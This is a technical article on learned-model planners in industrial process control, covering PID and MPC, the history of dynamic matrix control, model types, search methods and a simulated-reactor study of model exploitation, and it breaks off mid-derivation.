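# Planning with learned models in industrial process control: operator assistance and the safety case

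## How a plant is controlled and where a planner fits

Process control is the branch of engineering that keeps the temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions in an industrial plant at the values its owners want. Refineries, chemical works, paper mills and food factories depend on it. Most of the work is automatic. Instruments measure the process, and computers compare the measurements with targets and adjust the valves. People in a control room supervise the computers and take over when the automatic controls are not enough.

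A learned-model planner adds three parts to this arrangement. The learned dynamics model, which engineers fit to data, predicts the plant's next measurements from past measurements and actions. The objective scores the predicted outcome, for instance by energy use or product purity. The optimiser searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome scores best. How much harm a bad plan can do depends largely on the controllers beneath the planner, the operators, and the separate equipment that shuts the plant down in an emergency.

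### One column, from the valve up

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. The feed enters partway up a tall vessel full of trays. A reboiler at the bottom, usually heated by steam, boils the liquid, and a condenser at the top turns the rising vapour back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as the light product, and the rest, called the reflux, runs back down the trays. The heavy product leaves at the bottom. Increasing the steam and reflux makes the products purer but raises the energy bill.

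Sensors on the column measure tray temperatures, pressure, liquid levels and flows. Valves regulate the steam, the reflux, the cooling and the product streams. A valve opening is a manipulated variable, a quantity the control system can set directly. A setpoint is the value a controller has to hold, such as a tray temperature of 92 °C.

The simplest controllers connect one measurement to one valve. Nearly all of them use the PID rule (proportional, integral, derivative). Writing $e$ for the setpoint minus the measurement, the controller computes its output as

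$$u(t) = K\left(e(t) + \frac{1}{T_i}\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + T_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}\right)$$

The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term keeps adding correction until a lasting error disappears, and the derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constants $K$, $T_i$ and $T_d$ for each loop. One loop often sets the target for another. For example, the tray-temperature controller sends a setpoint to a steam-flow controller, and only the flow controller moves the valve. The distributed control system (DCS), made up of the plant's main control computers and the operators' screens, runs all of these loops.

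A PID loop contains no explicit model of the column, which becomes a problem when loops interact. Suppose the top product is impure and the top loop adds reflux. The extra cold liquid runs down and cools the bottom, so the bottom loop adds steam. More vapour then reaches the top, and the top loop adds reflux again. Each loop is correcting its own measurement, but together they can oscillate for hours.

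Model predictive control (MPC) handles such loops together. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes how an MPC algorithm uses an explicit model of the process to compute a sequence of future adjustments, applies only the first, then takes new measurements and repeats the calculation. The calculation can also include limits on valves, temperatures and purities, so that the algorithm acts before a limit is violated.

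A small invented example shows what planning adds. Let $s_i$ be the rise in a tray temperature $i$ minutes after the steam valve opens by one percentage point, and let $\Delta u_k$ be the valve move at minute $k$. For a column that starts at rest and responds linearly, the predicted temperature change at minute $k$ is

$$\hat{y}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\Delta u_{k-i}$$

If $s_1 = 0.5$ °C, $s_2 = 0.75$ °C, $s_3 = 0.875$ °C and so on towards 1 °C, an operator could raise the temperature by 1 °C by opening the valve by one point and waiting several minutes. A planner would find a faster sequence, opening the valve by two points now and closing it by one point a minute later. The predicted rise is then 1.0 °C at minute one and stays at 1.0 °C from minute two ($2 \times 0.75 - 0.5$) onwards. But if the real column responds faster than the model, rising by 0.7 °C per point in the first minute,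 the opening move alone raises the temperature by 1.4 °C. MPC detects the error at the next measurement and recomputes the sequence, whereas an uncorrected sequence would continue as planned.

Economic optimisers sit above MPC and set the column's targets. They use product prices, feed costs and, usually, a steady-state model of the plant. In the usual cycle, as Pantelides, Pereira and colleagues describe it in *Process Operations*, the software checks that the plant has settled, estimates its current inputs and model parameters from the measurements, and only then searches for better settings. Qin and Badgwell give the following typical intervals for the four levels.

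| Level | What it decides for the column | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| PID loops in the DCS | Valve positions that hold flows, levels, pressures and temperatures | Every second |
| MPC | Coordinated setpoints for the PID loops | Every minute |
| Unit optimiser | The most profitable steady operating point for the column | Every hour |
| Plant-wide optimiser | Steady targets for every unit in the plant | Every day |

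The time scales vary between plants. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) puts the economic level at hours to a few days. Operators work across all the levels. They can change a setpoint, switch a loop to manual and position the valve themselves, or turn the MPC off.

Much of the financial gain comes from how the control levels work together. The most profitable operating point of a unit often lies where several limits meet. If the purity of the top product varies, the plant has to aim well above the specification and pay for the extra steam. Steadier control earns money mainly by letting the optimiser move the setpoint closer to the limit. French engineers made this argument in the 1970s when they published the first industrial MPC applications. It applies equally to a learned planner, so a successful one tends to run the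 plant with less room for error.

Such a planner might fill a gap in the hierarchy. Pantelides and colleagues think that conditions in many plants do not hold steady long enough for a steady-state optimiser, especially as operators change production more often to follow markets. They find that, despite two decades of academic work on optimisers that account for dynamics, full industrial applications are mostly found where engineers have joined the linear MPC models of the individual units.

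### Alarms, interlocks and relief valves

Everything described so far exists to run the column well. A separate set of equipment exists to keep it from hurting anyone.

If a condenser loses its cooling water, vapour stops condensing and the pressure rises. The pressure controller opens the cooling valve fully, but this has no effect. At a preset pressure, an alarm sounds so that an operator can respond, in this case by cutting the steam. If the pressure keeps rising, an interlock closes the steam valve. An interlock is fixed logic that stops or isolates equipment when a measurement crosses a limit. For a hazard this serious, it is normally part of a safety instrumented system (SIS), whose sensors, logic and valves are separate from the DCS so that a fault in ordinary control does not also disable the protection. If the interlock also fails, a relief valve opens and vents the vapour to a flare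 or another safe place. The relief valve is a mechanical device, commonly a disc held shut by a spring, and needs no software or electric power.

These layers have limits that matter for a planner. An alarm works only if someone has time to respond to it. Pantelides and colleagues describe alarm floods, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage, and a planner's advice during a flood would compete for the operator's attention. Interlocks cover only the hazards that their designers identified, so they will not stop a planner from making off-specification product all night or fouling a heat exchanger over a month. No protective system works every time, and a planner can raise the demand rate, which is how often the SIS has to act, without anyone changing the SIS. If a planner pushes the column towards its pressure limit and the SIS has to act four times a year instead of once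 in ten years, the chance that a demand coincides with a failed sensor or a stuck valve rises accordingly.

### Why operators still make moves by hand

Operators still make adjustments despite this much automation, partly because the process changes. When a refinery switches to a different crude oil, the column receives a feed with a different boiling range. As the catalyst in the upstream reactor loses activity, the composition of the column's feed drifts over months. Heat exchangers also foul, and an operator who knows that the reboiler is dirty may add steam. Qin and Badgwell list changing operating conditions and catalyst ageing among the reasons process dynamics shift over time, and they note that industry lacked good methods for verifying whether a model had deteriorated since its controller went into service.

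Start-ups are harder still because the column begins cold and empty. Levels and flows pass through ranges where the usual tuning is wrong, and a linear model fitted near normal operation describes little of what happens. Operators typically follow a written procedure with many loops in manual, then switch them to automatic as conditions settle.

Qin and Badgwell point out that a controller can also lose a measurement through hardware failure, or lose a valve because it has reached the end of its travel or an operator has taken it over. Either loss changes the structure of the control problem. They recount a 1988 simulation of a catalytic cracker in which an oxygen analyser failed, leaving the controller with two temperatures that responded almost identically to every available move. A supervisory routine detected this and controlled only one of them. With the routine switched off, the controller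 made erratic and unacceptable adjustments, even though nothing was wrong with the process itself.

### Three places for a planner

In advisory mode, the planner displays a proposal, such as "raise reflux by 3 per cent and cut steam by 1 per cent", and an operator decides whether to enter it. A bad proposal affects the column only if the operator acts on it. Harm can occur when the operator accepts a bad proposal because the last fifty were good, ignores a good one, or loses time working out which it is. The approval step is therefore only as effective as the operator's ability to spot a mistake from the information on the screen in the time available.

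In direct control of setpoints, the planner writes targets to the DCS without an operator approving each one, as MPC ordinarily does. A wrong plan reaches the plant at the next interval. The PID loops still hold flows and levels steady around the new targets, but they do not protect against a bad target. For example, the model might underestimate how close the column is to flooding, the condition in which rising vapour holds liquid up on the trays and separation collapses. If the planner then raises the steam-flow setpoint by 10 per cent, the flow controller delivers the extra steam. A limit outside the model can catch the error. All the MPC products in Qin and Badgwell's survey allow hard maximum, minimum and rate-of-change limits on each adjustment, partly to prevent violent moves. Pantelides and colleagues recommend that any such software check its results before releasing them, and consider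 this check particularly important where no person stands between the software and the plant.

Direct control of valves removes the PID loops as well. The planner then has to reject every small disturbance itself, so it must run about every second instead of every minute. If the steam supply pressure jumps, no flow loop corrects the valve. If the planner's computer freezes, the valve stays where it was while the process keeps changing. A mistaken move can affect the column within seconds, and only fixed valve limits, an alert operator and the protective systems can stop it from leading to a hazard. This arrangement has little benefit for a slow process like distillation, because the PID loops already handle fast corrections well.

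A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It sets out the claims, reasoning and evidence so that others can check them. Because the claim is specific to that use and setting, a sound case for advisory mode on one column does not justify direct control of the same column, or advisory mode on the one next to it.

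### From plant tests to deep learning

Planning with a model fitted to plant data is more than fifty years old. Skogestad and Adams (2025), in *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control*, reprint a doctoral proposal that Charles Cutler, an engineer at Shell, wrote in August 1969. Cutler wanted to control a complex distillation column, which he represented by a table of measured responses, much like the numbers $s_i$ above. He noted that letting the valves also move at later times allowed the "planning" of future moves. He wanted the controller to choose its moves based on profit, whereas most optimal control at the time minimised error.

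Cutler got the chance to try it in 1973, when a strike left Shell's staff running the New Orleans refinery. He was by then process manager of the catalytic cracking department, and he wrote the program during three or four months locked in the plant. The test was on a furnace whose inlet temperature varied. According to the trade publication Control Global, the outlet temperature fell by 2 to 3 degrees after a disturbance that would have lowered it by 25 to 30 degrees under PID control. This is anecdotal evidence from one disturbance on one furnace, but Shell adopted the method.

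Cutler and his colleague Brian Ramaker presented the method as dynamic matrix control (DMC) at a chemical engineering meeting in 1979 and a control conference in 1980. In a patent application of October 1979, Prett, Ramaker and Cutler described the underlying procedure, which was to disturb the inputs by measured amounts, record the effect on the outputs, and use the record to predict future responses. Qin and Badgwell credit the method to engineers at Shell, whereas Skogestad and Adams credit Cutler alone. The 1969 proposal supports crediting Cutler with the idea, but by his own later account, Ramaker contributed to the furnace test with a program that supplied the model of the inlet disturbance.

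A French group independently developed a similar method, IDCOM. Qin and Badgwell date its first application to 1973 as well, and report savings of 150,000 dollars a year on a refinery fractionator and 220,000 dollars a year in energy on two columns in a PVC plant. By 1999 the vendors they surveyed had reported more than 4,600 MPC applications, and 67 per cent of those classified by industry were in refining. The vendors decided for themselves what counted as an application, so the total is a rough guide to scale. Pantelides and colleagues describe linear MPC on columns and reactors as now routine.

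The models behind these controllers came from deliberate experiments. In a typical plant test, engineers stepped each input 8 to 15 times, around the clock, for 5 to 15 days. Such tests are expensive, but they show a valve's effect clearly because engineers move it only to measure that effect. Ordinary operating records are cheaper but less clear, because operators usually moved the valve in response to something else that was also affecting the column.

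Neural networks entered commercial MPC in the 1990s. Of the 93 nonlinear applications in the 1999 count, 43 belonged to Pavilion Technologies and 6 to Aspen Technology, and both companies' products used neural networks. Those 49 applications were about 1 per cent of all the MPC applications reported. Pavilion trained its network on historical data to learn the plant's steady-state behaviour and fitted a linear model of the dynamics to data from plant tests. The combination could not represent a process that, for example, heats up faster than it cools down. Outside its training data, a network of the type then common predicts that moving a valve has almost no effect, so both vendors added safeguards. Pavilion put bounds on how strongly an input could affect an output in the model. Aspen's product calculated a confidence index and gradually switched the network off when the index was poor,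 leaving only the linear model.

Himmel and colleagues attribute the recent revival of interest to the growing supply of data and to deep networks' ability to find useful features in it without an engineer choosing them. A recurrent network can learn nonlinear dynamics over many variables, whereas the 1990s products kept the dynamics linear. Learned functions can now replace the model at any level of the hierarchy, or the controller. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, find the most industrial use so far in soft sensors, which estimate a hard-to-measure quality from easier measurements and do not themselves adjust the plant. Pantelides and colleagues describe newer nonlinear controllers that instead optimise directly on detailed physical models, because computers can now solve them fast enough.

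Lawrence and colleagues caution that a data-driven model may still be inaccurate far beyond the conditions it was trained on. Himmel and colleagues add that a plant's historical data may no longer describe the plant after redesign, fouling or a change of operating regime. Such errors cause wrong readings in a soft sensor, and in a planner they lead the optimiser to choose actions based on wrong predictions.

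## How a learned-model planner computes a proposal

A planner arrives at a proposal by predicting, scoring and searching. An invented electric heater is simple enough to follow through all three by hand. Let $T_k$ be the outlet temperature at step $k$, in degrees above its starting value, and let $u_k$ be the heater setting, which can go from 0 to 10. Engineers have fitted this model to past data:

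$$T_{k+1} = 0.8\,T_k + 0.5\,u_k$$

In each step the outlet keeps 80 per cent of its excess temperature, and every unit of heater setting adds half a degree. The temperature starts at 0, the target is 10 and the upper limit is 12.

### From measurements to a forecast

Engineers first list the measurements the model will predict, the actions the planner may change, and the disturbances it can measure but not change, such as the feed rate. The heater has one measurement, one action and no disturbances. For larger units, *A tutorial overview of model predictive control for continuous crystallization* (2025) recommends predicting a short list of quantities, made up of real measurements and the few product properties that matter for control. For instance, a crystalliser model can predict the median crystal size and leave out the rest of the size distribution.

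A short list omits part of the plant's condition. Engineers compensate by giving the model some history, so the one-step prediction becomes

$$\hat{y}_{k+1} = f_\theta(y_k,\dots,y_{k-l},\; u_k,\dots,u_{k-l},\; d_k,\dots,d_{k-l})$$

Here $y$ stands for the measurements, $u$ for the actions, $d$ for the disturbances, $l$ for the number of past steps and $\theta$ for the numbers that training adjusts. The heater model has two such numbers, 0.8 and 0.5, and a neural network has thousands. The crystallisation tutorial used ten past steps of ten seconds each. Past steps matter most where material takes time to travel. In a long tubular crystalliser, for example, a change at the inlet affects the outlet only after a delay.

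Training adjusts $\theta$ until the predictions match the recorded data, usually by minimising the squared error. The tutorial collected 100,000 training samples by applying random settings from across the permitted range and holding each for a varying time. This was easy because the crystallisers were simulated. On a real unit, at ten seconds per sample, the same record would take more than eleven days of random moves, about as long as a plant test for ordinary MPC.

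To look more than one step ahead, the planner feeds each prediction back into the model as if it were a measurement. Engineers call this unrolling the model. With settings of 10, 10 and 5.6, the heater model predicts 5, then $0.8 \times 5 + 5 = 9$, then $0.8 \times 9 + 2.8 = 10$. If there are disturbances, the planner also needs a forecast of them or must assume they keep their latest values.

Unrolling has a cost, because an error in the first prediction becomes part of the input to the second. A model with small one-step errors can therefore drift a long way over fifty steps. Training can reduce the drift by comparing whole forecasts with the record:

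$$\min_\theta \sum_k \sum_{j=1}^{H} \left\| y_{k+j} - \hat{y}_{k+j|k} \right\|^2$$

where $\hat{y}_{k+j|k}$ is the prediction for step $k+j$ made at step $k$, and $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps ahead. Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, trained their models of a simulated vinyl acetate plant on whole trajectories for this reason.

### Choosing a type of model

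| Model | Data needed | Outside the training data | Speed in the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Least; one plant test can be enough | Assumes the same response everywhere | Fast, and the search is simple |
| Recurrent network | A long, varied record | Unreliable, with no built-in warning | Moderate |
| Gaussian process | A small record | Its uncertainty estimate grows | Slows sharply as the record grows |
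| Ensemble of networks | As for one network | Members may disagree, which can serve as a warning | Slower with each added member |
| Grey-box | Less than a pure network | Better, if the equations are right | Depends on the equations |

Linear models are still the usual choice in industrial MPC because, as Himmel and colleagues explain, they simplify the modelling and the online search. They work less well when the process responds differently at different operating points. The crystallisation tutorial fitted a linear model to three simulated crystallisers and got good results only on the least nonlinear one.

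A recurrent network handles nonlinear behaviour by carrying a memory, called the hidden state $h$, from step to step. In its simplest form,

$$h_{k+1} = \tanh(W_x x_k + W_h h_k), \qquad \hat{y}_{k+1} = W_o h_{k+1}$$

where $x_k$ holds the current measurements and actions and training sets the matrices $W$. The network has to learn what is worth remembering, which is not always an advantage. In the tutorial's tests the mean squared error was 0.487 for the linear models and 0.146 for recurrent networks, but only 0.002 for ordinary feedforward networks that received the last ten steps directly. More elaborate recurrent designs may do better. In a greenhouse comparison, *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) found that a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent type built to retain information for longer, had one of the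 lowest errors. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) reports better control with recurrent networks than with linear empirical models, but counts the availability of data among the obstacles to industrial use.

A Gaussian process predicts by comparing the present situation with recorded ones and giving the most weight to the most similar. It also gives a variance, which grows as the present situation becomes less like any in the record. Training requires inverting a matrix with one row per data point, so doubling the data multiplies the computation by about eight. *A Hybrid PEM-GP Framework for Uncertainty-Aware System Identification of Quadcopters* (2026) reduces this computation by using a linear model for most of the motion and a Gaussian process only for what the linear model doesn't capture.

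The variance is also harder to use over several steps than over one. *Data-Driven Prediction and Control of Hammerstein-Wiener Systems with Implicit Gaussian Processes* (2025) reports tests on a simulated process for controlling acidity. In these tests, carrying the uncertainty through a recursive forecast made the error margins so wide that the optimiser could not find a feasible plan at any step.

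Engineers can get a rough measure of uncertainty from neural networks by training an ensemble of them on the same record, typically from different random starting weights. They treat disagreement between the networks as a sign that the data are insufficient to determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data are sufficient. When Dake and colleagues trained models from different random starting weights, the predictions hardly varied, yet the most profitable operating points the models implied were far from the plant's true optimum.

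A grey-box model combines known physics with parts fitted to data. Lawrence and colleagues distinguish two common arrangements. In a serial model, a learned part supplies an unknown quantity to the physical equations, such as a reaction rate in a mass balance. In a parallel model, a learned part corrects the prediction of the physical equations. For the heater, a parallel model could keep $0.8T + 0.5u$ and add a small network trained on the remaining error.

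The main advantage of grey-box models is that they need less training data. *Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics* (2026) trained models on as few as ten data points from a simulated reactor. The grey-box version kept following the simulation past the end of the training period, while two purely data-driven versions followed it less well. *Machine learning-based hybrid dynamic modeling and economic predictive control of carbon capture* (2025) modeled a unit that captures carbon dioxide on ships, and found lower errors with the grey-box model than with plain networks at each training-set size. In the greenhouse comparison, the grey-box model was nearly as accurate as the LSTM network and needed far less computation and memory.

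These results depend on the equations being right. Lawrence and colleagues warn that a serial model cannot be expected to improve on a purely physical one if the physical part has the wrong structure. The correction in a parallel model may be worthless when conditions differ drastically from those in the training data. Sound physics does not guarantee a good decision either. In the worst case, the settings recommended by Dake and colleagues' grey-box model lost close to 30 per cent of the profit, even though the model had correct mass balances and learned only the reaction rates. The worst loss with the purely data-driven model was over 50 per cent.

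A learned model makes planning faster only when the physical model is slow. On a two-stage crystalliser, the tutorial's controller needed 3.05 seconds of processor time with a neural network and 0.14 seconds with the physical equations. For the tubular crystalliser, the physical model was too complex to use in the controller, and the network version took 0.43 seconds. The true nonlinear equations were also faster in the acidity tests, with a median computation time of 0.01 seconds per control step, compared with 0.13 to 0.24 seconds for standard Gaussian processes and 0.30 seconds for a linear data-driven method.

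### Scoring a forecast

The planner needs one number for each candidate plan. It adds up a cost $\ell$ over the steps of the forecast and a final term $V$ for whatever happens afterwards:

$$J(u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}) = \sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \ell(\hat{y}_{j+1}, u_j) + V(\hat{y}_H)$$

It then looks for the actions with the lowest total that respect the limits:

$$(u_0^*,\dots,u_{H-1}^*) = \arg\min J \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_{\min} \le u_j \le u_{\max}, \quad \hat{y}_{j+1} \le y_{\max}$$

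Researchers in reinforcement learning usually maximise a sum of rewards instead, which is the same calculation with the sign reversed.

For the heater, let the horizon be three steps, the cost be the squared distance from 10, and $V$ be zero. The plan 10, 10, 5.6 scores $25 + 1 + 0 = 26$. A constant setting of 4 would eventually hold the heater at 10 degrees, but the first three temperatures are only 2, 3.6 and 4.88, so this plan scores 131. No allowed plan scores below 26, because even full heat cannot bring the first temperature above 5 or the second above 9.

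A real objective combines several aims. For the two-stage crystalliser, the tutorial's objective penalised the squared difference between the crystals' mean diameter and a target of 800 micrometres, rewarded feed and coolant flow, and penalised abrupt changes in the settings. The resulting plan first held the feed at its minimum, because a small stream cools faster, and raised it once the crystals had reached the target size. This sequence followed from the model, the limits and the weights on the aims; nobody programmed it. Engineers choose the weights partly by trial. The tutorial recommends setting the other weights first, then raising the penalty on changes until the plan contains no overly aggressive moves.

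The horizon should be long enough to include the slow consequences of an action. If a column takes hours to settle, a ten-minute forecast can understate the cost or benefit of extra steam. But longer forecasts take more computation and accumulate more error. As a compromise, a planner can use a shorter horizon and use the final term $V$ to estimate later consequences. *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst, 2026) used planners for simulated robots that forecast only three steps ahead and relied on a learned estimate of everything after that.

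### Searching for better actions

A person can easily optimise three heater settings by reasoning, but a planner that sets ten setpoints at each of thirty steps has to choose 300 numbers. Trying combinations at random would take too long.

Gradient search calculates how a small change in each action would affect the score. Suppose the search for the heater starts from settings of 5, 5 and 5. The predicted temperatures are 2.5, 4.5 and 6.1, and the score is 101.7. The score's derivatives with respect to the three settings are about −14.4, −8.6 and −3.9. The first is the largest in size because early heat affects all three temperatures. Raising each setting by 0.3 times the size of its derivative gives 9.3, 7.6 and 6.2, which lowers the score to 35.5. With a neural network, the software computes all the derivatives in one backward pass through the unrolled model.

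Gradient methods can also handle limits on the actions and on how fast they change. But a nonlinear model can have several locally best plans, and the search stops at the first one it reaches. Nassaji, Mitrai and Daoutidis (2026), in *Approximate Dynamic Optimization via Deep Neural Operators*, describe the usual remedy, which is to start the search from several different plans and keep the best result.

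The cross-entropy method needs no derivatives. It draws many random plans from a bell-shaped distribution, one for each action at each step, with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The model scores them all. The method then keeps the best few, called the elites, and fits a new distribution to them:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \text{mean(elites)}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{new}} = \max\{\text{sd(elites)},\, \sigma_{\min}\}$$

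The minimum spread $\sigma_{\min}$ stops the search from narrowing too early. After a few rounds, the planner returns the best plan found. Cai and colleagues typically ran four rounds of about 200 to 250 plans each and kept 32 elites. The method can work with any model that produces a score, including an old simulator without derivatives. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) criticises such sampling as computationally demanding because it ignores what gradients show about where to search.

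Cai and colleagues tested whether using gradients improves a planner enough to justify the extra computation. They gave two planners the same amount of computation, counting each gradient calculation as three forecasts. One used all of it on random plans, and the other used part of it to improve its eight best plans in each round by gradient steps. They compared the planners on 52 trained models covering 32 simulated robot tasks. On the ten models for which gradients had most improved the predicted score, the actual score rose by 67.8 points on average. On the other 42, the average gain was 0.2 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.9 to 3.4. The largest gains came on the robots with the most actions to choose, which suggests that gradients might help with a large plant, but those robots also had different tasks. The planner that used gradients took 41 milliseconds per decision,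 compared with 8 for the other, but this difference matters little for a planner that runs once a minute.

The same study separates search error, where the planner fails to find the plan that scores best on the model, from ranking error, where the model ranks plans in the wrong order. More searching cannot correct a ranking error. To see how a wrong ranking spreads, Cai and colleagues replaced the elites chosen by the model in the first round of a cross-entropy search with the plans that performed best in the simulator, then let the search continue on the unchanged model. The final plan was better in all 12 test cases, so the first ranking affects which plans the later rounds consider. A stronger search can also make the final plan worse. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, argue that a more efficient optimiser is more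 prone to model exploitation, the selection of plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

### Proposing the plan, or applying one step and replanning

Boney and colleagues list three uses for the finished plan. The system can carry out the whole sequence, offer it to an operator who may change it, or apply only the first action and replan, as MPC does. The choice matters when the model is wrong, as the heater example shows.

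Suppose someone has replaced the heating element since the engineers fitted the model. Each unit of setting now adds 0.7 degrees, but the planner still uses the old value of 0.5.

| Step | Predicted by the first plan | Whole plan carried out | Replanned at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Setting 10, reaches 5 | Setting 10, reaches 7 | Setting 10, reaches 7 |
| 2 | Setting 10, reaches 9 | Setting 10, reaches 12.6 | Setting 8.8, reaches 11.76 |
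| 3 | Setting 5.6, reaches 10 | Setting 5.6, reaches 14.0 | Setting 1.2, reaches 10.2 |

The open-loop plan exceeds the limit of 12 at the second step and is two degrees over it at the third. With replanning, the planner starts its second calculation from the measured 7 degrees. It solves $0.8 \times 7 + 0.5u = 10$ and gets $u = 8.8$. The real heater reaches $5.6 + 0.7 \times 8.8 = 11.76$, which is above the target but below the limit.

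Replanning helped because the measurement included the effect of the first mistake. Replanning did not correct the model, so the second forecast was wrong for the same reason as the first. If each unit of setting added 0.8 degrees, the same procedure would reach 12.16 at the second step and break the limit. A planner that must respect a limit despite such errors needs a margin, which constraint tightening provides. Replanning with the uncorrected model would also leave the heater at about 10.6 degrees in the long run instead of 10. Control engineers commonly remove this kind of offset by adding a smoothed version of recent prediction errors to the next forecast.

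In advisory mode, replanning depends on what the operator does. An operator who enters the first heater setting and waits for a fresh proposal gets the result in the last column. One who enters all three settings without replanning gets 14.0 degrees with the same planner and model. A proposal also goes out of date while the operator is reviewing it, so the software should recalculate it from current measurements before the operator enters it.

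### Learned solvers and policies

When the search takes too long, engineers can train a network to imitate its results. Nassaji and colleagues did so for a simulated batch reactor that makes acrylic polymer. The task was to find the reactor temperature over time that would make the polymer's molecular weight follow a desired profile. They first solved many cases with a conventional optimiser. They then used the solutions to train a neural operator, a network that maps one whole function to another, here from the target profile $p(t)$ to the temperature trajectory $u(t)$:

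$$\hat{u}(t) = b(p)^\top \phi(t)$$

One part of the network turns the target profile into a list of coefficients $b(p)$, and the other turns the time $t$ into a list of features $\phi(t)$. The product of the two lists gives the temperature at that time. The most accurate version also received sine and cosine waves of time as inputs, which helped it reproduce a dip in temperature midway through the batch. This version's mean absolute error on unseen cases was 0.081, compared with 0.102 for an ordinary network and 0.150 for a neural operator without the waves. With half as many training cases, this version's error rose to 0.143.

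Training such a solver requires solved cases, and therefore a model and an optimiser good enough to produce them. Any error in that model carries over into the solver. The reported errors measure only how closely the network matched the optimiser's temperatures, not how much a mismatch would reduce product quality. The conventional optimiser enforced limits on the temperature and its rate of change, but the formula above contains no such limits, so a plant would need a separate check on the output.

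A policy trained by reinforcement learning also skips the search. It is a function $u_k = \pi(y_k)$ that maps the current measurements directly to an action. Training improves the policy by trial and error, often in a simulator, until its actions earn a high total reward. Lawrence and colleagues say this approach needs heavy computation beforehand and almost none at run time, which is the reverse of planning. They judge that optimisation handles limits straightforwardly, while reinforcement learning is still immature, especially for limits on process conditions such as temperature rather than on actions.

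For the heater, an ideal policy trained on the fitted model would compute $20 - 1.6T$ and limit the result to between 0 and 10. At 0 degrees it gives 10, and at 7 degrees it gives 8.8, as the planner does, so it would reach the same 11.76 degrees on the altered heater. If the target drops from 10 to 8, a planner needs only one new number in its objective, but the policy has the old target built into its constants and must be retrained unless its designers made the target an input. A planner also produces a forecast that an operator can compare with what the plant does next, while a policy produces only the action.

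The names can mislead because many researchers use "model-based reinforcement learning" for systems, such as those of Boney and colleagues, that learn a model from experience and then plan with it at every step. Some systems combine a trained policy with a planner. Cai and colleagues started each search from the policy's suggested actions, which the planner then improved.

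## Simulation experiments: when the optimiser exploits the model

Model exploitation is easy to observe in a simulation, because researchers can carry out a bad plan without damaging anything and then compare the forecast with what happened. Boney and colleagues provoked it on a small simulated reactor, then tested penalising plans that look unlike past experience as a remedy.

### Raising production on Ricker's reactor

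N. Lawrence Ricker, a control engineer, published the simulated reactor in 1993. A single vessel represents both the reactor and the equipment that separates its product. One feed is pure A and the other is a mixture of A, B and C. A and C react in the vapour to form D, the liquid product. B does not react, so a purge stream has to carry it away. Three valves regulate the two feeds and the purge, and ten measurements cover the flows, the pressure, the amount of liquid and the composition of the purge. The plant shuts down at 3000 kPa. (The main text of the paper prints 300 kPa, but the appendix gives 3000, which fits the pressure target of 2850.)

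Boney and colleagues recorded about 500,000 steps of data while giving Ricker's PI controllers (PID without the derivative term) random setpoints. A step in their plans lasted six minutes. At that rate, the data cover almost six years of constant setpoint changes, far more than a real plant would provide. The team used the data to train a recurrent network with 80 LSTM units to predict the next measurements from the ten measurements and three valve positions.

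The task was to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol/h as fast as possible. The objective measured the distance from three targets: a production rate of 130 kmol/h, a pressure of 2850 kPa and 63 per cent A in the purge. The plan covered 300 steps, or 30 hours, so the optimiser had to choose 900 valve positions. It started from the moves the PI controllers would make on the learned model and improved them with 10,000 iterations of Adam, a common form of gradient search.

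Boney and colleagues then applied the whole plan to the simulated reactor without replanning. The plan moved the valves abruptly, the reactor's behaviour diverged from the forecast, and the pressure rose above the shutdown limit. The objective included a target for pressure but not the shutdown limit. Adding the limit might not have helped, because the optimiser would have checked it against the predicted pressure rather than the pressure in the simulated reactor.

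The size of the record did not prevent this. PI controllers had produced all of it, so it probably contained few abrupt combinations of valve moves, and the network's predictions for such moves could be wrong in either direction. The optimiser favours plans that these errors make look better than they are. Suppose that 1,000 candidate plans would each cost 50 in the plant, and that the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest estimate will typically be about 34. The planner picks that plan, but the predicted saving of 16 does not exist. Gradient search goes further, because it adjusts the plan in whichever direction lowers the estimate. Boney and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack, in which someone alters the input to a trained network until it gives the output they want.

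### Deriving a penalty for unfamiliar plans

Their remedy starts from the probability of seeing part of a plan in the past data. Let $x_\tau$ be a short window of the plan, containing successive measurements and valve positions. On the reactor a window had five steps of 13 numbers each. Let $p(x)$ be the density of such windows in the record, which is high for common windows and low for rare ones. Adding a familiarity term to the planner's cost $J$ gives

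$$J_{\text{reg}} = J - \alpha \sum_\tau \log p(x_\tau)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much familiarity counts. A rare window has a very negative $\log p$, so it raises the cost.

Estimating a density over 65 numbers is difficult. Gradient search, however, needs only the direction in which $\log p$ increases, and a denoising autoencoder can supply it. This is a network that receives a recorded window with random noise added and learns to return the original. Write $\tilde{x}$ for the noisy window, $\sigma_n$ for the standard deviation of the noise and $g$ for the network. Since training minimises the squared error, the ideal network returns the average of all the originals that could have produced $\tilde{x}$:

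$$g(\tilde{x}) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde{x}]$$

The density of noisy windows is the original density blurred by the noise:

$$p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) = \int p(x)\,\mathcal{N}(\tilde{x};\,x,\,\sigma_n^2 I)\,dx$$

Differentiating the bell curve $\mathcal{N}$ with respect to $\tilde{x}$ multiplies it by $(x-\tilde{x})/\sigma_n^2$. The integral then contains the average of $x$ given $\tilde{x}$, which is $g(\tilde{x})$:

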